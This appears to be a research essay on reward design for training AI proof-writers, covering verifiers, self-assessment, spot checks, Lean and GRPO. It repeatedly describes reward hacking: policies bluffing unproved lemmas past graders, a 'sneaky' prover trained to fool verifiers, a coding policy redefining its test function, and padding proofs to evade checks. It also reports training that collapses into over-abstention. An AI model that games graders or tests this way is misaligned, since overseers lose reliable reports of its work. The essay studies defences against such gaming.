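Using the self-assessment to admit a gap in the proof doesn't make the verifier more likely to find it, because the verifier scores the proof without reading the self-assessment. Admitting the gap earns a higher average reward than falsely claiming the proof is correct when the detection rate $d$ is above one half. At a detection rate of 80 per cent, admitting the gap earns 0.344 on average and a false claim earns 0.2. At 40 per cent, admitting it earns 0.552 and the false claim 0.6.

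Raising the 0.24 weight wouldn't change the threshold. The proof earns the same reward whether the self-assessment is candid or false, so the comparison depends only on whether the self-assessment matches the verifier's score. The probability of a match is $d$ for a candid self-assessment and $1-d$ for a false one.

Admitting the gap in the proof itself scores higher than a false claim only when $d$ is above 0.76, and it never scores higher than admitting the gap only in the self-assessment. At high detection rates, the policy does best by writing the proof as though it were complete and then listing its flaws in the self-assessment. That helps a developer who reads both parts, but not someone who receives only the proof. Showing the self-assessment to the proof's scorer would remove the inconsistency, but it would also raise the threshold for admitting flaws to 0.76.

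The policy's incentive to admit gaps depends on how often the verifier catches the ones the policy itself can detect. In each round of training, the policy started from the verifier's weights, so the two probably detect many of the same gaps, which should encourage the policy to admit them. If neither detects a gap, the policy will claim the proof is complete and get full reward.

The self-assessment reward also gives GRPO something to reinforce on problems the policy can't solve. If every attempt in a group fails and the verifier catches them all, attempts that admit failure receive 0.24 and those that claim success receive 0.

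Moshkov and colleagues largely copied this reward design in 2026 but changed the weights to 1 and 0, which removes the self-assessment reward. Admitting a fatal gap in the proof then earns 0 and a bluff earns $1-d$, so bluffing never earns less than admitting the gap. Neither their published experiments nor those of Shao and colleagues compare the two settings, so nobody has shown how much the 0.24 weight on self-assessment contributes.

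### Labelling new proofs without experts

As the policy improved, its errors became subtler and experts needed longer to mark its proofs. Shao and colleagues automated the labels used to retrain the verifier:

1. The verifier reads a proof several times independently.
2. Whenever a reading reports a flaw, the second grader checks the objections several times. The reading counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it.
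3. If enough valid readings agree on the lowest score that any reading gave, the proof gets that score. If no reading produced a legitimate objection, the proof gets 1. The developers discard any other proof or send it to an expert.

Suppose the first grader reads a proof with an unproved lemma eight times. It scores the proof 1 in five readings and 0 in three, and the second grader confirms the objections in two of those three. If the rule requires two confirmed readings, the proof gets 0, even though most readings gave it 1. The method relies on the fact that checking a stated objection is easier than finding a flaw.

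This process replaced experts entirely in the last two rounds. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with expert judgements but give no figure.

More readings make it more likely that at least one catches a gap, but if they all miss it, the proof is labeled 1. Retraining then rewards the verifier for passing that gap. Moshkov and colleagues found a proof on which this would have happened. Three versions of their model read it eight times each, and all 24 readings gave it full marks. A separate jury of models gave it 0, because the proof assumed a false symmetry under rearranging columns and a counterexample refuted its answer.

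Models can also be wrong when they unanimously reject a proof. Yang and colleagues had three models judge each proof five times in total and kept only the proofs on which all five verdicts agreed. People then checked samples from each combination of problem source, writing method and model. They agreed with only about 31 per cent of the unanimous rejections in a sample of 13 reworded USAMO proofs by GPT-5-mini. Yang and colleagues dropped that whole combination from the training set. The checks took under 100 hours, compared with at least 1,200 for marking all 20,904 items by hand.

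### Contest results and who marked them

On the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 used the refinement procedure described earlier, starting with 64 proofs and reading each one 64 times. It stopped after 16 rounds or when a proof passed all 64 readings.

| Test | Result | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Experts |
| Chinese Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | Experts |
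| Putnam 2024 | 118 of 120 marks | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench | Ahead of Google's DeepThink on the basic half, competitive on the advanced half | DeepSeek's experts |
| 91 in-house problems | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | The system's own verifier |
| IMO 2024 shortlist | Scores improved as the policy revised its proofs | The system's own verifier |

The best human score on that Putnam was 90. The expert marks are good evidence that the whole system can write sound proofs, but they don't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the search. The comparison on in-house problems is weaker evidence, because DeepSeekMath-V2 was trained to meet that verifier's standards and its rivals weren't.

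There is less evidence about candour. Shao and colleagues say the system typically identified the real flaws in its proofs when it didn't fully solve a problem, but they don't say how often. On the shortlist problems, the proofs that the policy itself rated highest scored well above its average, again according to the system's own verifier.

Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, used DeepSeekMath-V2 to grade a smaller policy, SU-01, during training. They used a pass-or-fail score and gave no reward for self-assessment. They warn that such a grader is more vulnerable to faults in its judgement than an answer check is. To protect it, they replaced malformed or highly repetitive outputs with a fallback answer before grading. That blocks formatting tricks, but it wouldn't stop a policy from covering an unjustified step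 with a phrase such as "by a standard argument".

After SU-01 had trained on final answers, a stage with a proof grader raised its score on the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench from 25.2 to 38.1 per cent. Its scores on the basic half and on IMO-AnswerBench rose by less than half a point, so the gain was concentrated on hard proofs. The grader may not account for all of the gain, because the same stage also had the policy practise repairing failed proofs and reuse its rare successes.

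With repeated checking and revision, SU-01 earned 35 out of 42 from human experts on both the 2025 IMO and the 2026 USAMO. It failed IMO Problem 6, the tiling problem, by rearranging columns, which can split a rectangular tile into separate pieces. The same kind of mistake passed 24 readings in Moshkov and colleagues' test.

### Training a policy to deceive the verifier

DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier learns from mistakes that the policy happens to make. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an older method that trains a policy to produce convincing mistakes. In its prover-verifier game, one model plays two roles. The helpful role is rewarded for correct solutions that a smaller verifier scores highly, and the sneaky role is rewarded for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly. The verifier then trains on solutions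 from both roles, and the cycle repeats.

Kirchner and colleagues tried this on school arithmetic. Over successive rounds, the sneaky role needed more training to fool the verifier, and its errors became subtler. People given 45 seconds per solution also became better at judging the helpful role's work. However, the helpful role solved fewer problems than a model trained only on final answers, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax.

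Making the verifier as large as the policy didn't make it more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a policy can predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. DeepSeekMath-V2 could have the same weakness, because its policy starts from the verifier's weights.

In its original form, the game also can't teach a verifier to find unjustified steps. It counts a solution as correct if the final answer is right, so a solution that skips a reason but gets the right answer belongs to the helpful role. In a version for proofs, the sneaky role could remove the argument for one lemma from a sound proof and be rewarded if the verifier missed the gap. The label would be reliable because the trainer would know where the gap was.

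### Deducting marks or discarding the attempt

Once a grader has flagged an attempt, a developer can lower its reward or leave it out of training. Experiments on coding problems have compared the two options, using Qwen3-4B as the policy, which could cheat by redefining the function that tested its code. Without any countermeasure, it learned to cheat in about 79 per cent of its answers.

With a perfect detector, penalties reduced cheating to about zero and discarding reduced it to 0.9 per cent. Discarding removed successful cheats but kept correct answers that included tampering with the test function, and this tampering continued to increase. When the experimenters made the detector wrong 10 or 30 per cent of the time, penalties still prevented more cheating than discarding did. But they also did more damage to the policy's coding, probably because the penalty applied to the whole attempt,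 so false alarms discouraged sound code.

Penalties could also fail to deter cheating. In one run with a detector that was right 90 per cent of the time, a cheat earned 0.5 if caught and 3.5 if missed, or 0.8 on average. An honest wrong answer earned 0.5, so cheating still had a higher average reward. The experimenters repeated each set-up only three times and the outcomes varied widely, so small differences mean little.

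Every proof grader that Moshkov and colleagues tested made at least one kind of error far more often than that detector did. They tested the graders on 300 mostly difficult proofs and measured errors against the verdicts of the jury of models. The last column below shows signal strength, calculated as before as one minus the sum of the two error rates.

| Rule for accepting a proof | Bad proofs accepted | Good proofs rejected | Signal |
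|---|---|---|---|
| General model, all 8 readings pass | 31.6% | 22.8% | 0.46 |
| Two specialist models, all 16 readings pass | 1.1% | 81.3% | 0.18 |
| Two specialist models, 12 of 16 readings pass | 25.4% | 30.9% | 0.44 |

Moshkov and colleagues chose the strictest of the three rules for their contest system, where rejecting a good proof usually only delays the search. As a training reward, that rule would give most good proofs the same score as bad ones, and its signal would be the weakest of the three if the errors were random. The looser rules give a stronger signal at first, but they accept at least a quarter of the bad proofs, and a policy could learn what those proofs have in common.

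## Checking a sample of the steps

A developer can also have the grader pick a few steps from each proof and require the policy to justify each one in full. If the grader picks "clearly divisible by 3" from the proof about $n^3-n$, the policy has to write out the case for each of the three remainders, and the grader marks that short argument separately.

This tests whether the policy can justify the step, not whether the proof already does. The policy can easily justify routine omissions, which should reduce false alarms, but it may learn to leave out anything it could supply on request. A developer who wants complete proofs can add the extra justifications to the text or tell the grader to accept only reasons that the proof already contains. None of the training systems described so far samples steps like this, so the support for it comes from arithmetic and from evidence on related methods.

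### How often a random check finds a gap

Suppose $g$ of a proof's $n$ steps are unjustified and the grader checks $k$ steps at random. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose the steps, and $\binom{n-g}{k}$ of them avoid every gap. The chance of checking at least one gap is therefore

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-g}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

With 20 steps and 5 checks, the chance of checking at least one step with a gap is 25 per cent if the proof has one gap and 60 per cent if it has three. For a single gap the formula reduces to $k/n$, so an 80 per cent chance of checking that step takes 16 checks. The grader must also recognise the gap when it checks the step. If it does so 80 per cent of the time, 5 checks have a 20 per cent chance of detecting a single gap.

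A one-in-four chance of catching a gap is far too low for certifying a proof. Training can tolerate a lower chance because it depends on average rewards over thousands of attempts, and a policy that leaves a gap in every proof will lose marks on a quarter of them. But checking only a sample of the steps makes the rewards noisy. If two attempts contain the same gap and the grader checks it in only one, GRPO wrongly favours the other.

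A policy could also make its gaps harder to find by writing more steps. Splitting routine algebra until the proof has 40 steps would halve the chance of finding a single gap, to 12.5 per cent. Checking a fixed share of the steps, rather than a fixed number, prevents this.

### Spot checks in peer grading

Lecturers with large classes have a similar problem when students mark one another's work. One way to encourage careful marking is to reward students whose marks agree. But Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) point out in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that students can also agree by judging essays on length or grammar, which takes only a glance. They prove that a general scheme based only on students' reports can't guarantee that honest marking is a student's best strategy. Model graders trained to agree with one another could likewise end up grading on surface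 features.

In their alternative, a teaching assistant also marks the work with probability $p$, and the student's reward then depends on agreeing with the assistant. Otherwise the student gets a fixed reward. If careful marking takes effort worth $c$, and earns $D$ more than careless marking when the assistant checks, then it is worthwhile once $pD$ exceeds $c$. With $c=2$ and $D=8$, the probability of a check must exceed 25 per cent. Adding rewards for agreement between students didn't reduce the checking required in any of the schemes they analysed.

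Occasional checks on a policy's steps could discourage bluffing for the same reason, but the result assumes an unbiased trusted marker. A model grader that tends to accept "by a standard argument" as a justification is biased, and checking more often won't correct the bias.

Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, reduce the assistant's work by making the rate of checking depend on the mark a student reports. In one of their examples, 80 per cent of the work is good, three students mark each piece and each student is right 90 per cent of the time. With a fixed rate of checking, the assistant must mark half of the work, compared with 18 per cent under the variable rate. Students earn a reward only when the assistant checks them. The paper's formulas set the rate at about 10 per cent for students who report the common mark and 29 per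 cent for those who report the rare one, so a lazy student who always reports the common mark earns little.

For proofs, the equivalent would be to check more often where the policy has the most to gain from bluffing, such as at the lemma that makes the problem hard. But Zarkoob and colleagues note that varying the rate can give participants new ways to manipulate the scheme. A policy could learn to make its gaps look like routine steps, so some checks should remain random.

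The peer-grading system *Mechanical TA 2* (2021) picks work to check at random by default, but a lecturer can set it to target high marks instead. Targeting high marks would be sensible in training, because a gap in a proof does most harm when the grader gives the proof a high score. *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading* (2016) arranges the markers in a hierarchy so that the lecturer's work doesn't grow with the class. A training run could use a similar hierarchy, in which people check a few of a strong model's verdicts and the strong model checks a sample of a cheaper model's.

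### Spreading an error across the text

Random checks work well when a single defect does little damage to the whole. A warehouse inspector who opens five boxes out of twenty learns something useful about the rest, and a shipment with one bad box is still mostly fine. Random checks are less suited to proofs, because one false lemma may leave the result unproved even if the other 19 steps are sound.

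Computer scientists can avoid this problem for formal proofs. *Probabilistically checkable proofs* (Sudan, 2009) explains that if the writer uses a format that spreads any error over most of the text, random consistency checks can reveal it.

Polynomials show how this is possible. Two different polynomials of degree at most 10 agree at no more than 10 points. Suppose a writer encodes a proof as such a polynomial and lists its values at 1,000 points. Changing any part of the proof then changes at least 990 of the values, so a checker who reads a few at random is very likely to see a change. The checker also has to test whether the values come from any such polynomial, since a cheat could list numbers that don't. Real constructions are much more elaborate.

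*Small PCPs with Low Query Complexity*, by Harsha and Sudan, gives a construction in which the checker reads only 16 bits of a proof. The checker always accepts a correct proof, and it rejects any supposed proof of a false statement with a probability close to one half. Ten independent checks would miss such a proof about once in a thousand times. The construction makes proofs much longer, with a length that grows slightly faster than the cube of the original. Ignoring constant factors, a proof of 1,000 symbols would become one of more than a billion.

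This doesn't help much with ordinary proofs. Someone would have to translate the prose into a formal language before encoding it, and Lean could then check every step directly. Harsha and Sudan's guarantee also concerns false statements, but when a policy includes unjustified steps in an olympiad proof, the statement it is trying to prove is usually true.

### Reading the whole proof many times

A developer can have the grader read the whole proof repeatedly instead of sampling steps. If the grader has an independent 20 per cent chance of catching a gap on each reading, the probability that it catches the gap at least once in 16 readings is $1-0.8^{16}$, or 97 per cent. Mahdavi and colleagues choose training examples with a rule of this kind, accepting a solution only if the grader approves it on every one of several readings.

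False alarms accumulate in the same way. If each reading of a sound proof has a 2 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, 73 per cent of sound proofs will receive at least one in 64 readings, the number DeepSeekMath-V2 used on its hardest problems.

Experiments suggest that real readings are far from independent. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) had the model gpt-oss-120b judge whole proofs up to 64 times each. They allowed it to reject at most 5 per cent of the valid proofs and measured the share of invalid ones it rejected. On Putnam problems, that share was 41.4 per cent with 16 readings and 39.7 per cent with 64. On research problems, it was 35.6 per cent with either number. Rejecting a proof after any objection in 16 readings did worse, because it rejected more than 10 per cent of the valid proofs in both sets.

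In one case from Ospanov and colleagues, Kimi-K2.5 graded an olympiad solution 16 times and gave it 7 out of 7 every time, although the human mark was 0. With a different prompt, which they call blind, the same model's 16 scores averaged 0.69. In one of those blind readings, it listed six major problems, including a false claim with no justification. The model could therefore detect the faults, but it took off no marks for them in any of the 16 readings with the first prompt. Extra readings are likely to be more useful with a different prompt or model than with the same one.

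Shared blind spots also make contest systems stop searching too early. Moshkov and colleagues report that the two IMO proofs that earned one mark each had passed the system's final panel within the first 100 minutes of their sessions. If a grader had caught the errors, the search could have continued.

### Solvers and graders that agree on a wrong proof

A grader is especially likely to share a policy's mistakes if the two are copies of one model and the policy keeps revising its proof to answer the grader's objections. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a loop can settle on a wrong solution that both copies accept. It cites results for Huang and Yang's pipeline on the 30 advanced problems in IMO-ProofBench. For 28 of them, the pipeline produced a solution that its own grader gave full marks five times, but a grader with a human reference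 solution judged most of these solutions completely wrong.

That number probably overstates how often the two copies shared a mathematical blind spot, because Dang and colleagues traced the problem to a loophole in the grader's instructions. In their own run of the pipeline, one solution was explicitly labeled incomplete and contained claims of only two partial results, but the grader passed it five times in a row. A grader that looks only for faulty steps will find little wrong with an honest partial proof. Random step checks have the same weakness because they can't select a missing step, so a grader also needs to check that the proof answers the whole question.

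Dang and colleagues' own pipeline also provides evidence. When they removed its method for testing individual claims, the internal grader gave 6 out of 7 to a completely wrong solution, and the run stayed stuck on that solution.

That method selects the claims that a stalled proof depends on and removes them from their context. Fresh copies of the model then try to prove each claim and its negation. If the grader accepts a proof of only one, the pipeline records that result for the next round. If it accepts proofs of both, at least one proof must be wrong, so the pipeline treats the claim as unresolved. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full pipeline scored 55 per cent on the 30 problems. Without the claim tests, it scored 34.3 per cent, even with ample extra computing.

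The pipeline also checks each draft for lazy phrasing and sends back any draft that contains it with the instruction "Derive explicitly". Choosing steps to check this way would take little compute in training, although a policy would soon learn which phrases to avoid.

### Choosing steps by suspicion

Like DeepSeekMath-V2's labelling process, Nie and colleagues' system, OSVerify, relies on the fact that confirming a specific error is easier than finding one. A model looks for errors in the whole proof, then in each half and each quarter. The system then examines every proposed error 16 times with the full proof in view, each time labelling it unreal, minor or substantial. It rejects the proof if any one error gets enough "substantial" labels.

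The instructions for finding errors tell the model to object to a step as unjustified if the proof fails without it and a competent reader couldn't supply the reason by standard methods. This is close to the distinction between an unjustified step and a permissible omission. But under this test the model would accept "clearly divisible by 3" even in a first course where giving the reason is the point of the exercise.

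Nie and colleagues designed the system for experts who have to find a few valid proofs among many invalid ones. The task, which they call one-sided verification, is to reject as many invalid proofs as possible while keeping false rejections below a fixed limit. The table shows the share of invalid proofs that gpt-oss-120b rejected when it could reject at most 5 per cent of valid ones.

| Test set | 16 readings of the whole proof | OSVerify | OSVerify after training |
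|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam problems | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Contest problems (Hard2Verify) | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| Research problems (First Proof) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

On average, OSVerify cut the number of invalid proofs an expert would have to read by 46 per cent, or by 57 per cent after Nie and colleagues trained the part that judges proposed errors. They chose the rejection thresholds on the test proofs, which usually overstates a method's performance. But a threshold chosen on 100 other Putnam solutions also worked well, rejecting 45 of 58 invalid proofs and 2 of 50 valid ones.

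The results on research problems provide little evidence about unjustified steps. For those problems, a gap counts as minor under the instructions if the proof states the claim and gives a coherent route to it, even when the missing derivation is difficult, so many asserted lemmas would pass.

Using stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints that Nie and colleagues tested it on. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, but the papers' main conclusions still held after correction, which is consistent with Sienicki and Sienicki's audit. OSVerify also found a mistake that human readers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed in a paper on the Manin constant conjecture in number theory.

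OSVerify would use a lot of compute as a training reward. It used about 187,000 tokens per proof on the contest problems, so grading one batch of 2,048 attempts would take about 380 million tokens. A developer could run it on a random share of the attempts that pass a grader that uses fewer tokens. Nie and colleagues didn't train a policy against OSVerify, so it is unclear how quickly a policy would learn to write gaps that the search overlooks.

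### Step labels from Lean

Because Lean accepts no gaps, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used it to label the steps of ordinary prose proofs. Claude models wrote each step as both a sentence and a Lean command, called a tactic. The models didn't see Lean's response, so they couldn't fix their mistakes. Steps before the first failure were labelled correct, and the rest incorrect. In one proof about groups, step 5 asserted without justification that conjugating by $y$ leaves $x$ unchanged, so steps 5 and 6 were labelled incorrect.

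The result was 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps, produced without human marking. A small verifier trained on them labelled every step correctly in 74.7 per cent of held-out proofs, up from 48.2 per cent before training. The same model trained on an older set of human labels did so in 60.3 per cent. The gain was much smaller when the task was to pick a correct proof from 16 olympiad proofs. The verifier succeeded 35.9 per cent of the time, against 32.4 per cent for a random choice.

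Some of Lean's rejections were caused by errors in translating the proofs, not by errors in the mathematics. Before the final filtering, another model reviewed 47 proofs labelled incorrect and found no error in 20 of them. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues then removed failures that seemed to come from the Lean code alone. In the largest remaining category, unjustified assumptions, the reviewing model still judged 13 of 30 flagged steps sound. The researchers attribute most of these to faulty Lean code, but the reviewing model may also have missed some real gaps, as model graders often do.

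Translation isn't a problem if the policy writes its proofs in Lean. Kim and Yun trained such a policy in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (June 2026), adding a reward for each tactic to the usual reward for a complete proof. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error get one score, and the failing tactic and all later ones get another. The algorithm subtracts the group's average success rate from each score and applies the result to the first token of the tactic. Unlike basic GRPO, this method can treat a sound step differently from the error that follows it.

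The gains were modest. With 64 attempts per problem, one model's success rate rose from 56.7 to 59.2 per cent on MiniF2F, a set of contest problems, but stayed at about 19 per cent on ProofNet, which covers university mathematics. Lean accepts tactics that do nothing to advance a proof. If accepted tactics score highly enough, a policy could earn reward by writing such tactics before the step it can't prove.

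### Formalising every proof

Given these results, a developer might prefer to translate every prose proof into Lean and reward only those that Lean accepts. *Magenta* applies a similar standard to its solutions to the 2026 IMO problems and uses a model judge to check that the Lean version covers all of the prose.

Such a judge is necessary because the translation can be wrong. An error may cause Lean to reject a sound argument. If the translator states an easier theorem than the original, Lean will accept a correct proof of that easier theorem, and a policy could learn to write in ways that make this more likely.

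A good translator can also hide a gap by filling it. Where the prose has "clearly divisible by 3", the translator may supply the three remainder cases or have one of Lean's automated commands find a proof. Lean then correctly accepts the result, but the policy gets credit for reasoning that the translator added. Wu and colleagues suspected the same fault in model graders that filled in a missing rule. Lean can't detect it because it checks the translation, not the prose, so the judge would need instructions to look for arguments that appear only in the Lean version.

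The other obstacle is the effort and expense of formalisation. Nie and colleagues still describe formalising research proofs as costly, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say that translating informal proofs takes expert-level effort. The main difficulty for training is that the grader would have to translate thousands of attempts for each update. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues avoid this by running Lean only once, to build the verifier's training data.

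A developer could also translate only the sampled steps, together with the definitions and earlier results they use. With 5 checks on a 20-step proof, the developer would translate about a quarter of the argument and would still miss a single gap three times in four.

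## One skipped lemma under the three designs

A single missing proof is enough to compare partial credit, deductions and spot checks. Problem 2 of the 2025 USAMO is a good example because Ma and colleagues print its full marking scheme, which has a separate checkpoint for the final lemma.

The problem concerns a polynomial $P$ of degree $n$ with real coefficients, no repeated roots and $P(0) \neq 0$. For some $k$ smaller than $n$, every polynomial of degree $k$ that divides $P$ has a coefficient equal to 0. The solver must prove that $P$ has a root that isn't real.

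The reference solution assumes that every root is real and reduces the problem to $n = k+1$. Removing one root from $P$ then leaves a polynomial of degree $k$, and there are $n$ ways to do this. Each of these polynomials has a zero coefficient in one of the $n-2$ positions between the first and last, so two of them have a zero in the same position. A short calculation shows that removing both of the corresponding roots from $P$ leaves a polynomial with two consecutive zero coefficients.

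The final lemma is that such a polynomial can't have roots that are all real and distinct. For example, $x^3 - 8$ has no $x^2$ or $x$ term, and its only real root is 2. The proof uses the fact that the derivative of a polynomial has a root between any two of the polynomial's real roots. So if a polynomial's roots are all real and distinct, the roots of each of its successive nonconstant derivatives are too. But differentiating enough times moves the two zero coefficients to the end, so the resulting polynomial is divisible by $x^2$ and has 0 as a repeated root.

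The scheme awards its seven marks as follows:

- 1 mark for the reduction to $n = k+1$
- 2 marks for showing that two polynomials have a zero in the same position
- 2 marks for deducing the two consecutive zeros
- 2 marks for proving the lemma, or 1 for a partial proof

This design gives nothing for merely stating theorems, and it caps the total at 5 if the lemma is flawed. A solution that lacks only the lemma's proof therefore gets 5. If a grader counts a partial proof of the lemma as flawed, the cap cancels the mark for that proof, so attaching a bad proof gains nothing. Under the IMC scheme, a bad proof of the lemma scored one mark more than no proof.

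### Admitting the gap or asserting the lemma

Suppose the policy has done everything except prove the lemma. It can mark the lemma as unproved, or it can assert that the lemma is well known and present the proof as complete. Let $d$ be the rate at which the grader detects the unproved assertion.

With partial credit, the admission scores 5. The assertion scores 5 if the grader catches it and 7 otherwise, so its average is

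$$5d + 7(1-d) = 5 + 2(1-d).$$

This is never below 5. All-or-nothing marking gives the admission 0 and the assertion an average of $7(1-d)$, so asserting is again never worse than admitting, and its advantage is three and a half times as large.

Now suppose a caught assertion loses $P$ extra marks. The admission scores higher on average only if

$$P > \frac{2(1-d)}{d}.$$

This is the earlier rule for discouraging guesses, with a gain of 2 marks from a successful bluff. Under all-or-nothing marking, the gain is 7.

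| Detection rate | Average for asserting, partial credit | Deduction needed | Average for asserting, all-or-nothing | Deduction needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 6.56 | 7.1 | 5.46 | 24.8 |
| 50% | 6.00 | 2.0 | 3.50 | 7.0 |
| 80% | 5.40 | 0.5 | 1.40 | 1.75 |

The 22 per cent in the first row is the rate at which Gemma-4-E2B rejected arithmetic solutions with a deleted step.

On a scale that stops at 0, a caught assertion can lose at most 5 marks. If it loses all 5, asserting averages $7(1-d)$, which is below 5 only when $d$ is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent. Below that rate, no deduction within the scale can bring the average under 5.

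More generally, if an admission is worth $a$ marks, the detection rate has to exceed $1 - a/7$. Under the olympiad convention that gives an unsolved problem at most 2 marks, it would have to exceed 71 per cent. More generous partial credit therefore lowers the detection rate needed to reward candour. But Chen warns that it also weakens the incentive to finish the proof, since proving the lemma then adds only 2 marks.

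### Raising the detection rate

Spot checks help by raising $d$. Suppose the grader catches the missing proof 22 per cent of the time on an ordinary reading, and a random check of 5 of the 20 steps independently catches it 20 per cent of the time. The combined probability is $1 - 0.78 \times 0.80$, or about 38 per cent. The necessary deduction then falls from 7.1 marks to 3.3, which fits within the scale.

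The grader can also use the marking scheme to decide where to look. If it always checks the final lemma and recognises a missing proof there 80 per cent of the time, the combined rate is 84 per cent and a deduction of 0.4 marks is enough. A second check by the same model would probably help less, because it would have the same blind spots.

Making a grader list errors before it gives a mark can also make it stricter. When Ma and colleagues tried this, the average excess in o4-mini's marks fell from 0.76 to 0.32. But o3, whose marks had been about right on average, became slightly too strict and less accurate. The experiment measured total marks, so it doesn't show how many more unproved lemmas either model caught.

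### Deductions that GRPO cancels

The calculations so far compare average scores, but GRPO trains on advantages. If a developer multiplies every score by a positive number $a$ and adds $b$, the advantages stay the same:

$$\frac{(a r_i + b) - (a\,\text{mean}(r) + b)}{a\,\text{std}(r)} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

When a group contains only two different scores, the advantages depend only on how many attempts got each. Scoring failed proofs −1 or even −100 instead of 0, while successful ones still score 1, therefore has no effect. A deduction changes the advantages only if the group also contains an attempt with a third score, such as a proof that admits its gap and scores above a caught bluff.

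The next table shows a caught assertion in two groups of four. The attempts that got stuck have 1 mark each for the reduction.

| Other attempts in the group | Deduction | Score of the caught assertion | Its advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One admitted gap (5), two stuck (1, 1) | None | 5 | +1.00 |
| One admitted gap (5), two stuck (1, 1) | 3 marks | 2 | −0.15 |
| Three stuck (1, 1, 1) | None | 5 | +1.73 |
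| Three stuck (1, 1, 1) | 3 marks | 2 | +1.73 |

In the first group, the deduction turns reinforcement into mild discouragement. In the second it does nothing.

At the start of training, most groups will probably look like the second one, because the models that Petrov and colleagues tested on the 2025 USAMO almost always claimed success. A developer would first have to get the policy to admit some gaps, perhaps by giving it standard wording for this.

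The size of the deduction can also stop mattering once admissions are common. Suppose 15 attempts out of 16 admit the gap and one asserts the lemma. The asserting attempt's advantage is +3.87 if the grader misses the gap and −3.87 if the grader catches it, whether the deduction is half a mark or five. Asserting then has a positive expected advantage whenever $d$ is below one half. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives this effect for a model that can answer a question or abstain. When answers are so rare that a group contains at most one, GRPO in effect treats the penalty for an error as equal to the reward for a correct answer. The size of the penalty still matters if answers are more common, or if the algorithm subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

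A developer can give negative scores, but very large deductions distort the comparisons among the other attempts. At a detection rate of 10 per cent, the formula puts a caught assertion 18 marks below an admitted gap, at −13. If the group also contains a complete proof (7), an admitted gap (5) and a stuck attempt (1), the stuck attempt has a positive advantage of 0.13, so training reinforces it. The complete proof's advantage exceeds the admitted gap's by only 0.26, compared with 0.70 if the caught assertion had scored 0.

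### Confidence thresholds

Researchers have proposed similar penalties for factual questions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that if only correct answers score, "I don't know" is never the best reply. They suggest stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a loss of $t/(1-t)$ for a mistake. A model whose answer is right with probability $c$ then gains on average from answering when

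$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad c > t.$$

For a threshold of 75 per cent, the penalty is 3 points (the paper misprints it as 2).

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that giving $t$ points for abstaining and 0 for a mistake creates the same incentive, because one set of scores is a rescaling of the other. GRPO would produce identical advantages from the two. The USAMO scheme with the largest possible deduction also has this form, with 7 for success, 5 for an admission and 0 for a caught assertion, so its threshold is 5/7. A factual question has an answer key, but here the threshold applies to the probability that the grader accepts the proof, which is $1-d$. The policy could assign probability 1 to the lemma being true and still claim a proof it doesn't have.

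Tests of stated thresholds have had mixed results. Kalai and colleagues gave four leading models 4,326 factual questions, and the models abstained more often as the threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four smaller open models. At a threshold of 75 per cent, adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent changed the rate by less than one percentage point. A fixed phrase may therefore be a good way to get admissions into a group, but the policy won't necessarily use it for the right lemmas.

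Moon also trained one model on examples of when to answer at thresholds of 50 and 90 per cent. The model answered 31 per cent of questions at the 50 per cent threshold, but only 17 per cent at 30 per cent, a more lenient threshold it had not been trained on. At 75 per cent it answered almost nothing. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered more than 93 per cent. This training used fixed examples to imitate, not rewards. Moon cites reinforcement-learning experiments in which a model trained with varying penalties responded only weakly to them, while models trained for one penalty each did better. For proofs, a developer would probably do best to keep the deduction fixed throughout a run.

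Models may also misjudge what they can prove. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, giving itself at least a 50 per cent chance of solving each. After about three weeks of attempts, 75 were still open. Models can presumably judge more easily whether they can prove a missing lemma in an olympiad problem. Even a model with a good estimate may underuse it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a one-point rise in Gemma 27B's confidence offset a rise of only about 0.66 points in the stated threshold.

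Training with penalties can also make a model abstain far too often. Che and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions. On 500 questions that it could usually answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right at least 94 per cent of the time. Removing the reward signal from the hard questions prevented the collapse, so penalties on hard questions had taught the model to refuse easy ones. These runs didn't divide by the standard deviation, so that step can't have caused the collapse.

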